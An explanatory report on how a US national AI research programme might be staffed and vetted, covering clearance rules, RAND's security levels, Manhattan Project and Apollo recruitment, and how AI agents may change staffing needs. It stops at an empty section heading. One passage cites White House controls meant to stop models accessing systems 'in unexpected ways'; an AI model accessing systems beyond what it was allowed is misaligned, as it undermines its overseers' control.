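# Staffing and Security Vetting for a National AI Research Programme

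## What a national AI research programme would be and what security vetting means

A national AI research programme is a large, government-directed effort to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers might work in state laboratories, in laboratories that contractors run for the state, or in private AI companies under state security rules. As of December 2026, the United States has several proposals for such a programme but has not created one. Its government has formed closer ties with frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable models.

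A programme on this scale would need thousands of people, and many of them would have to pass security vetting. Vetting means checking, before and during employment, whether a person is fit to handle secrets or sensitive systems. For government secrets, the check usually ends in a decision on whether to grant a security clearance, which is formal permission to receive classified information up to a stated level.

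### The proposals

Most of the proposals compare the programme to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts that project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000 people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the comparison in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. In the chapter "The Project", he predicts that the US government will take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade, because no start-up could protect it from foreign states. He imagines a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site.

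Five months later the idea reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress on the security side of trade with China. In *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), part of its annual report, the Commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations and that the Commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain. The Commission also wanted multiyear contracting authority for payments to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). That sounds more like buying from industry than building a new Los Alamos.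 Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnership and gave no specific investment strategy.

Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, examined the practical side more closely. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent twelve months on the question and interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators, constitutional lawyers and researchers at the leading companies. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier company, and that other powers probably have too. Outsiders can't check this because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has redactions. Still, many of their recommendations are for security measures that the companies would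 need with or without a national project.

Some advocates of state control have aims other than winning a race with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take a dangerous technology away from oligarchs, and nationalisation for that purpose might need far less secrecy. Others reject the move towards state control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both central control and public ownership, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

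### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, stored in a set of files. The files can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers points out that anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. A thief would then need only enough chips to run the model, and would not have to pay to train it.

Research methods are a separate target for theft. Companies keep secret the techniques that make training cheaper or give a model new abilities, and Aschenbrenner calls these "algorithmic secrets". Extrapolating from past gains in efficiency, he estimates that American companies' lead in them could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. In 2024 he thought protecting these secrets was more urgent than protecting weights, because a rival would gain little from the weights of a model of that time, while the companies were already developing the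 methods that later models would use.

Researchers also carry secrets in their heads. A data centre with no outside connection can stop them from copying a file, but not from explaining an idea over dinner or taking a better-paid job abroad. Aschenbrenner compares AI companies with quantitative trading firms, whose staff told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their advantage. He finds the comparison encouraging because those firms do keep their secrets.

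Vetting staff does not prevent theft that requires no insider. In distillation, for example, an outsider collects a large model's answers through its public service and trains a smaller model to imitate them, which reproduces part of the larger model's ability.

How many people would need vetting depends heavily on which of these things the programme sets out to protect. In 2024, *Situational Awareness* described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets and almost no background checks. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that most of the companies had since improved their security somewhat. Aschenbrenner also thinks that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, but he would still put all research staff through extreme vetting and have them work in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed and guarded space for the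 most closely held secrets.

Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Nevo said most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. The two men are partly talking about different assets, since Nevo's small groups are the people with direct access to the weights. If methods deserve the same protection, the strictest rules would also have to cover the researchers who invent and use those methods.

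### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo's team, grades defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop. Much of the later debate uses its scale.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and scattershot attacks by more skilled groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who spend limited effort on any one target |
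| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale first mentions insiders explicitly at SL3, but they also matter at every higher level because a state can combine methods. AI Frontiers describes an SL5 attacker as an organisation of 1,000 people or more, able to run an operation for years. It could probe the target's network, recruit agents at any rank of its staff and tamper with hardware on the way to the data centre, all at the same time. Vetting would be one defence among many. Nevo reserves SL5 for a project important enough that keeping out such an attacker is critical.

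One of the main arguments for state involvement also comes from this scale. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help. Aschenbrenner argues that a government can also subject employees to intense vetting and threaten them with prison for leaking.

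### Classified information and clearances

Classified information is information that an authorised official has marked for protection because its release could harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a release: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Clearances have the same names, and a person with a Top Secret clearance is also eligible for material at the two lower levels.

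The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own clearances, L and Q. They exist because the Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear weapons information in a special category, Restricted Data. A Q clearance requires roughly the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance and can give access to all levels of Restricted Data. An L clearance is closer to a Secret clearance, and the only Restricted Data it covers is classified Confidential.

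A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. The government grants one after investigating the person and evaluating the findings. To see a particular secret, the person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that information. A Top Secret clearance alone, for example, does not entitle a naval engineer to read warhead designs.

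This distinction would be important in an AI programme. Managers could clear several thousand people but give only a few dozen access to the weights, with other groups confined to their own part of the research, a division security officials call compartmentation. The number of clearances would then show how many people were eligible to receive secrets, but would be a poor guide to how many knew any given one.

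### Three ways to organise the programme

In a state laboratory, the government employs researchers as civil servants or military staff. Their agency decides whether they may hold a clearance, usually based on an investigation by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most US government background investigations. The agency controls hiring, vetting and dismissal, and must recruit on government terms.

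Contractors run nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia. At these contractor-run laboratories, the government owns the site and sets the security rules, while a company or non-profit hires and pays the staff. The department decides who gets an L or Q clearance, so a researcher can satisfy the employer and still be unable to do the job without one.

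When private companies work under state security rules, researchers stay with their employers and the government applies its rules to them through contracts, regulation or voluntary agreement. If a company takes on classified work, it needs government approval to hold the material, and the staff on that work need clearances. The company can't grant clearances, and employees can't apply for them themselves. Other staff go through whatever screening the company chooses and employment law allows.

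This last arrangement leaves a gap, because under Executive Order 13526 the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it. A training method that a company invents with its own money for its own products is normally a trade secret, even if a foreign intelligence service might want it, and the clearance system doesn't automatically apply to the people who know it. Applying it to them would take a government contract, a new legal rule or the company's consent.

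Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise the companies outright or contract with them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The president might also use it to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners, but the result could in practice resemble nationalisation. Whether the law allows this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

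### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The current arrangement is closest to the private-company form, but most of the security rules are missing. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being the term his administration has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The force is a committee with no budget or statutory authority, whose job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and other groups (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has since adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and on the federal government's responsibility for it, is due within 120 days of the announcement (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), or by about the start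 of February 2027.

Two of its four leaders also oversee federal vetting rules in their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence, whose office sets clearance policy across the government. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets suitability standards for federal employment. If the administration decided to extend vetting to AI researchers, the officials who write the rules would already be involved.

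Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September and on 3 December agreed dates for carrying it out, but none of the dated commitments deals with checking employees. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee review. The controls concern the behaviour of models and should ensure, in the White House's words, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

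Security ties have also grown in other ways. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry, also voluntary, for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum issued the same month, bears on vetting inside the companies.

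The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the largest of the government's own AI research efforts. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, so its goal is to apply AI to science, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in the $5 billion mission, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, as Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. Private industry has been involved from early on. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, described a first official meeting with 24 technology companies,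 including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mission's contractor-run laboratories have working clearance offices that a national AI programme could use, though most people who train frontier models work elsewhere.

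## How earlier scientific mobilisations found their staff

The Department of Energy's contractor-run laboratories descend from the Manhattan Project, which got most of its people through universities and companies instead of hiring them into government. Two other mobilisations may in some respects be better guides to staffing an AI programme. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered physicists to develop radar during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme recruited engineers in peacetime to land astronauts on the Moon.

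### The size of the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the bomb project for the US Army through the Manhattan District, a new branch of its Corps of Engineers. Contractors employed 125,310 people on the project at its peak in June 1944, 22 months after the district began work, according to the district's official personnel history. Of these, 84,547 worked in construction and 40,763 in operations and research. Higher figures, such as AI Frontiers' and the figure of about 130,000 in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, probably include soldiers and government employees.

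Many more people passed through the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reads a chart in the same official history as showing about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures by the end of 1946. He estimates that about 485,000 of the hires came before the end of the war. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000 people, but that probably overstates the number of individuals, because a labourer who quit and came back would count as two hires. Wellerstein accepts that some of the 610,000 may be repeats.

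Scientists made up a small part of this workforce. By Wellerstein's reading, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had at most a couple of thousand people, or less than 2% of the peak workforce. Other scientists worked at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia, but most of the "operations and research" staff ran factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington state made plutonium. Operators replaced construction workers as those plants were finished, and by May 1945 construction was down to 34,815 workers while operations and research had risen to 68,928.

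### Hiring through universities and companies

Early research on the atomic bomb took place in universities, under contracts with a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The army became involved in 1942. According to Atomic Archive, officials thought secrecy would be easier inside one of the armed services, and the Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants.

The army left most of the hiring to its contractors. Research contracts with universities brought in many of the country's leading scientists, who stayed on a university payroll while the government reimbursed the universities for their salaries. The chemical company du Pont moved managers and technical staff from its other businesses to Hanford. Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the Oak Ridge plants, brought senior people from its own factory at Kingsport and from Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New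 York. The army therefore gained working teams whose managers already knew which people to trust with which tasks.

Other employers were often reluctant to release their staff. Manhattan Project contractors negotiated for individual scientists and executives, and the army argued that the war effort needed them. If a firm still refused, the War Manpower Commission, which controlled the wartime labour market, could declare the person available anyway. The Manhattan District was also the first organisation to benefit from a system of labour priorities, under which government employment offices sent applicants to a favoured employer before telling them about other jobs. By mid-1944 it had the top priority in the country.

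Skilled workers were sometimes still hard to find. When Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more electricians, the War Department, the electricians' union and Groves arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time. Late in 1944 Los Alamos needed 190 machinists and toolmakers. The army sent out teams, each with an officer, a recruiter and a security agent, and found the workers within a month. Paid recruiters toured the country looking for ordinary labourers, on routes the Commission had chosen. In one month at Hanford, employment offices supplied only 12% of the new hires.

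### Physicists and personal networks

When Los Alamos began recruiting in early 1943, the Radiation Laboratory at MIT had already taken many of the best physicists. The government had set it up in late 1940, again through a university contract. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who invented the cyclotron, persuaded Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester to direct it and helped recruit the first staff from his colleagues and former students. The organisers also approached people at a nuclear physics conference at MIT that autumn. Most of the early recruits knew little about radar, but they were good at building new instruments and already knew each other. The laboratory grew from a few dozen people in its first months to nearly 4,000 by the summer of 1945, including technicians, mechanics and office staff.

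J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, used similar methods. He spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit in person, as Atomic Archive recounts, and scientists then began arriving from Princeton, Chicago, Minnesota, Stanford, Purdue and other universities. The Nuclear Museum lists whole research groups that came from Berkeley, Stanford and Purdue, as well as individuals such as Richard Feynman from Princeton. The scientists brought equipment, including a cyclotron and two Van de Graaff accelerators, so they could start experiments without waiting for new machines.

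Two of the physicists Oppenheimer most wanted, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, worked at MIT's Radiation Laboratory. The army had planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, and both men objected. Bacher agreed to join but promised to resign the moment Los Alamos became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and served as a consultant. The army never carried out the plan, and Los Alamos staff remained civilian employees of the University of California, apart from the soldiers who joined them later.

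Fear of Germany made recruiting for the Manhattan Project easier. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist who worked at Chicago and Hanford, remembered that everyone was terrified the Germans were ahead. In an account that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, she recalled that many of the project's leaders had studied with the scientists who would be building a German bomb. Few members of the project learned before the war ended that the German effort had not got very far.

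By the autumn of 1944 Los Alamos was short of staff, particularly physicists, and personal recruiting could not fill the gap because few people were left to approach. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific overseers, sent every scientist Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare, according to Atomic Archive. He also hired all the civilian machinists he could find and arranged for soldiers to fill other posts.

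### Émigré scientists and the British Mission

Refugees from fascism did much to start and staff the American bomb project. Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, both from Hungary, helped draft the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Enrico Fermi had left Italy after its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. He was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. At Los Alamos, the German-born Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists.

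Britain also sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, starting around the beginning of 1944, under a wartime agreement to share atomic research. Several were refugees from Germany or Austria. Rudolf Peierls joined Bethe's group after Edward Teller left it to work on the hydrogen bomb. Four years earlier in Birmingham, Peierls and Otto Frisch had worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. They had time for the problem partly because Britain had excluded them, as foreigners, from its secret work on radar.

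The Allies benefited from that exclusion only by luck. Admitting foreign-born scientists also harmed security, since another member of the British group, Klaus Fuchs, was passing information to the Soviet Union. Even so, the United States probably could not have built the bomb as quickly with only native-born staff.

### Draft deferments and soldier-scientists

The Manhattan District depended on younger scientists, many of whom the military could have drafted. Its technical problems were so new that only recent graduates and a few older professors had any relevant training. Other war projects had already hired most of the experienced people.

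The law did not allow the army to exempt a whole project. Each man's case went to one of 6,270 local draft boards, and secrecy prevented his employer from explaining what he did. Groves personally supported 31 early applications from young scientists and technicians. Late in 1943, as the rules tightened, the army set up its own office to screen requests, staffed by people who had worked for the draft system. It also set up a panel of three officers to review cases. Universities used the same route, and National Archives files include requests from Brown University's chemistry department and from Columbia for employees on a uranium project.

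From then until the end of 1946 the army approved 61,219 applications, including renewals. The total is a poor measure of how many scientists the army protected, because nearly 15,000 applications were for men the forces had already rejected or restricted to limited service, and the army used the applications to control absenteeism and unauthorised strikes and job changes. The system did keep the people the project needed. Officials found only one case in which a contractor lost a draft-eligible employee it needed and the army failed to get him back.

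When the draft took staff from project laboratories, the army often returned them to the same work in uniform. In May 1943 it created the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit for soldiers with technical skills, with an initial allowance of 334 men. Recruiters also searched army camps, university training programmes for soldiers and a national register of scientists. By August 1945 they had individually selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men. The Nuclear Museum gives a lower peak of about 1,800 for the detachment. That figure may cover only Los Alamos, where the army counted 1,917 enlisted men in November 1945. Most of the men had no more than a bachelor's degree, and many were mechanics, machinists or electronics technicians.

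The army kept these men in uniform because discharging healthy young men in wartime to take secret civilian jobs would have caused resentment, and because military discipline gave it more control over people who knew secrets. Even after transferring out, soldiers had to report each change of address, and those with sensitive technical knowledge could not serve anywhere the enemy might capture them.

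### Pay and turnover

Wartime wage controls limited what employers could offer, but the Manhattan District thought that university staff probably received the largest raises of anyone on the project. They had given up long vacations, book royalties, lecture fees and academic freedom for exacting work alongside better-paid people from industry. Officials considered some of their demands excessive but agreed to them because the project could not succeed without these people. The normal salary limit was $9,000 a year, but the army approved about 150 salaries between that and $26,500 for industrial specialists and managers.

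Keeping workers proved harder than hiring them, at least at the big sites. In the spring of 1944, about 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month. At the site's peak construction workforce of 43,800, that rate would mean nearly 9,000 departures a month. The monthly rate for construction workers at Oak Ridge was 17%. At Tennessee Eastman's plant it was 6.6% in early 1945, equivalent to about four-fifths of the workforce leaving within a year. About a fifth of the men dismissed from that plant were dismissed for security reasons, and half for absenteeism.

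Workers leaving Hanford mostly blamed illness, family, a move or bad conditions. Only 2% mentioned wages, but workers' behaviour suggests that pay mattered more than this. When du Pont cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, resignations among electricians and other scarce trades rose sharply because they lost overtime pay. Groves ordered the week raised to 54 hours, and turnover fell. The government also withheld a certificate of availability from workers who quit while the project still needed them, and without one they could not take another job for 60 days.

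Once those controls ended after the war, the atomic laboratories began poaching each other's staff. Scientists complained about their pay and conditions, and in March 1946 a committee led by Loomis, a University of Illinois professor, recommended higher salaries and more generous employment policies. The army adopted the committee's report as a ceiling for future raises. Officials then began to consider common pay rules to stop the laboratories bidding against each other.

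### Apollo and peacetime recruitment

The Department of Energy, in a 2010 history, calls the Manhattan Project the organisational model for American "big science" in the later twentieth century. Apollo also relied on contractors but had no wartime powers over labour. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five fiscal years and that of Apollo at $98 billion over fourteen, both in 2008 dollars. Each cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output in its most expensive year.

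By its own count, NASA had about 10,000 civil servants and 36,500 contractor employees in 1960. Five years later it had some 34,000 civil servants and 377,000 contractor employees, so more than nine in ten people worked for contractors. These figures cover all of NASA's programmes. In fiscal 1966, Apollo received $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in funding. If staffing was proportional to funding, Apollo employed about 270,000 people at its peak, well below the 400,000 that popular accounts often give.

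NASA could grow this fast because much of its workforce already existed. It began as a reorganisation of an older aeronautics agency and took over the army's rocket team at Huntsville, Alabama. When Canada cancelled its Arrow fighter aircraft in 1959, NASA hired about 30 of the engineers who lost their jobs. Most contractors were aerospace firms that had built missiles and aircraft, and NASA's orders gave them a reason to keep hiring. The workforce also shrank quickly, with contractor employment down by about half by the first Moon landing in 1969.

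### Coercion and captured expertise

The Soviet bomb project used both force and privilege. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of an emergency programme. Prisoners mined uranium and built secret towns, while leading scientists received much higher pay and better housing. German specialists taken from the Soviet occupation zone worked on some of the technical problems. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, but he gives no source and the number is at best a rough guide.

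The United States also recruited from defeated Germany. Starting in 1945, the armed forces brought in about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists under Operation Paperclip, both to use their expertise and to keep it from the Soviet Union. The best-known group, Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers, came as a team, later moved to Huntsville and joined NASA in 1960. They led the development of the Saturn V, the largest single item in Apollo's budget. Officials softened the security files of some recruits whose Nazi records might have kept them out, an early example of a government compromising its vetting for people it badly wanted.

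| Programme | Time to peak | Headcount | Main employers | Main recruiting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 22 months, to June 1944 | 125,310 contractor employees at peak | Companies and universities under army contract | Contractors' own staff, personal approaches, labour priorities |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | Nearly 5 years, to mid-1945 | Nearly 4,000 at peak | MIT | Personal networks of physicists |
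| Apollo | 4 to 5 years, to about 1965 | About 411,000 at peak, all NASA work | Aerospace contractors | Large contracts and transfers of existing teams |
| Soviet bomb project | No reliable date | About 600,000 in total, by a second-hand estimate | The state | Assignment, privileges, prison labour |
| Operation Paperclip | No clear peak | About 1,600 specialists in total | US armed forces at first | Contracts offered in defeated Germany |

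### How far the comparison holds for AI

For the most part, the Manhattan Project's scientists felt a wartime duty and earned little. The project still had to compete for its staff, because shipyards, aircraft factories and other war laboratories wanted the same people. The government could settle many of those contests by order, since it could transfer workers between employers, hold down wages elsewhere and decide who went to the front.

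The United States has no such system in 2026. Even the Defense Production Act could not make a researcher work on the project, because its power to prioritise government contracts excludes employment contracts. California, where most frontier companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In this respect, the market for AI researchers looks more like that of 1946, when the laboratories were poaching each other's staff, than that of 1944.

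The financial incentive has also reversed. A university physicist who joined Los Alamos or a similar laboratory could expect a raise, whereas a researcher who left a frontier AI company for a government salary would usually take a large pay cut. A sense of duty might offset some of the difference. Without a war, though, researchers are likely to disagree about whether a national programme is necessary, and some of the people it needs may oppose it.

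The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb project and Apollo with federal energy research to see why the first two are hard to copy. Both had one clear goal and a government customer. Energy research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. AI falls in between. A government might be the only customer for a secret military system, but AI companies also sell general-purpose models to the public, which funds their researchers' pay. "Build AGI" is also a less definite goal than landing on the Moon, since experts disagree about what would count. Gibbons's complaint that nuclear analogies misdirect AI policy therefore has some merit when applied to recruitment.

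The headline figure of 125,000 workers is a particularly bad guide to how many AI researchers a programme would need, because two-thirds of those people worked in construction and most of the rest ran plants. Aschenbrenner imagines a few hundred core researchers at a secure site, which is fewer than the staff of Los Alamos. A large programme might still need many thousands of people to build and run data centres, but it could hire most of them the way any other builder or operator does.

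The project's reliance on existing employers looks easier to repeat. Moving a working team under a new contract avoids some of the delay and loss of pay involved in making everyone a civil servant, and Apollo showed that it doesn't require a war. Recruiting through respected scientists should also still work, because researchers care who their colleagues will be. A few well-known recruits might bring their groups with them, and without such people higher salaries might do little to help. The programme would also need to look beyond senior staff, because AI changes quickly, as nuclear physics did in 1943, and much of the useful experience belongs to people who finished their studies recently.

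Foreign-born scientists were so important to the Manhattan Project that an AI programme modelled on it would depart from that model if it were open only to citizens. Working conditions could be another obstacle. The army gave up its plan to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, even though the country was at war and feared a German bomb. A government that tried to impose military rules on AI researchers would have less leverage than Groves did, and the researchers would have more jobs to choose from elsewhere.

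## How many people would be needed and how many exist

A single AI company can now be more than twice the size of wartime Los Alamos. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to registration filing figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Comparable figures for its rivals are hard to find. Google, Meta and SpaceX develop AI inside much larger businesses, so their total headcounts mostly reflect other work. OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026), but it is a small part of the company.

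Anthropic has grown so fast that at least four-fifths of its staff joined within the past 21 months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A vetting office for such a company would spend most of its time on new hires, and a slow clearance process would leave a large part of the workforce idle.

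A national programme could do without Anthropic's sales and customer-support staff, but it would probably need more security staff. It might also have to run its own data centres rather than rent them as a company would.

### The jobs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Other staff prepare data, test the models, run the data centres, protect the project and handle its administration.

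Frontier companies don't publish a full breakdown of their staff by job, so the numbers in this table are assumptions. They are for a programme that is about as ambitious as one leading company, has its own data centres and has no commercial products.

| Job | Assumed staff | Access to weights or research secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 500–1,000 | Most know secret methods, few need to copy weights |
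| Engineering | 1,000–1,500 | About half know secret methods, and a few dozen can reach the weights |
| Data and evaluation | 300–600 | Most use unreleased models or see sensitive test results |
| Data-centre operation | 500–1,000 | Physical access to machines, no need to know methods |
| Security | 300–600 | About a third control or monitor access to secrets |
| Administration | 400–800 | Little or none, apart from senior managers |
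| Total permanent staff | 3,000–5,500 | |
| Construction | Several thousand, temporarily | None |

Aschenbrenner's figure of a few hundred core researchers would be at or below the bottom of the range for research. A programme that merged several companies could need two or three times as many researchers and engineers as the table shows, at least until managers removed duplicate projects.

Few of these people need direct access to the weights, as Nevo said of AI companies. Researchers can run experiments through an internal service that returns the model's answers without releasing the weights. The main exceptions are engineers who maintain the storage and the systems that load a model onto chips. Secret methods are harder to confine because researchers need to know what their colleagues have tried, and many engineers learn a method by writing the code for it.

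Evaluators can learn dangerous information without access to the model's weights. The law and policy site Just Security points out in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that a test of a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons could release controlled information to whoever runs it. Staff who use an unreleased model may also get answers that the public version would refuse to give. Just Security still expects most employees at a frontier company will never need controlled information.

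Data-centre technicians don't need to understand AI research, but they pose a risk because they can open the machines that hold its results. Construction workers normally leave before the building holds any secrets, but they could hide equipment in it. In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow.

If the programme protected research methods as well as weights, the strictest vetting would cover all researchers and evaluators, half the engineers and a third of the security staff. On the table's assumptions, that is about 1,400 to 2,550 people. Including data-centre staff would bring the total to between 1,900 and 3,550, though their checks could focus on sabotage and theft. Protecting only the weights might reduce the number to a few hundred.

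### What AI agents can do

Frontier companies already give much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during those months, so better task selection may explain some of the improvement.

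AI agents' success rate varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

These percentages don't translate directly into staff savings, because someone has to check what an agent has done. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person must redo every failed attempt from scratch. With a 46% success rate, the average human time per task is:

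0.5 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.1 hours

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves about 30% of the person's time, assuming half an hour of checking. The saving would be just over 60% at a success rate of 79%, and only 8% at 25%. If checking took an hour and a half, an agent with a 46% success rate would save nothing.

### Junior staff, senior staff and reviewers

Junior staff are the easiest to replace. Their work often includes watching training runs, fixing broken experiments and writing short pieces of well-specified code, all of which agents now do. In a September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that demand for its internal technical support had fallen. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments, and attendance fell so far during 2026 that one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building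 an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These agents still need supervision. Over the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A programme could therefore hire fewer juniors per project, but hiring none would be unwise, since today's juniors are the most obvious source of senior researchers in five years.

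Senior researchers are harder to replace with AI agents. OpenAI classified its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. By August agents were doing more of every kind of work, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their advantage in ideas, so a staffing plan made in 2026 may soon be out of date.

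The need for reviewers is growing. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code going into production, and engineers deliver on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Human code review has become the bottleneck, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the total gain. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and agents make it eight times faster, a week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of the original time, so the engineer's output rises by a factor of only about 1.8.

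Reviewers usually need to be experts. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from one of its models. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14. A new graduate might well miss an error of that kind in an unfamiliar proof or training method. The senior people who choose the research would therefore also have to do much of the reviewing, and they could become the scarcest group in the programme.

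### The effect on total staff

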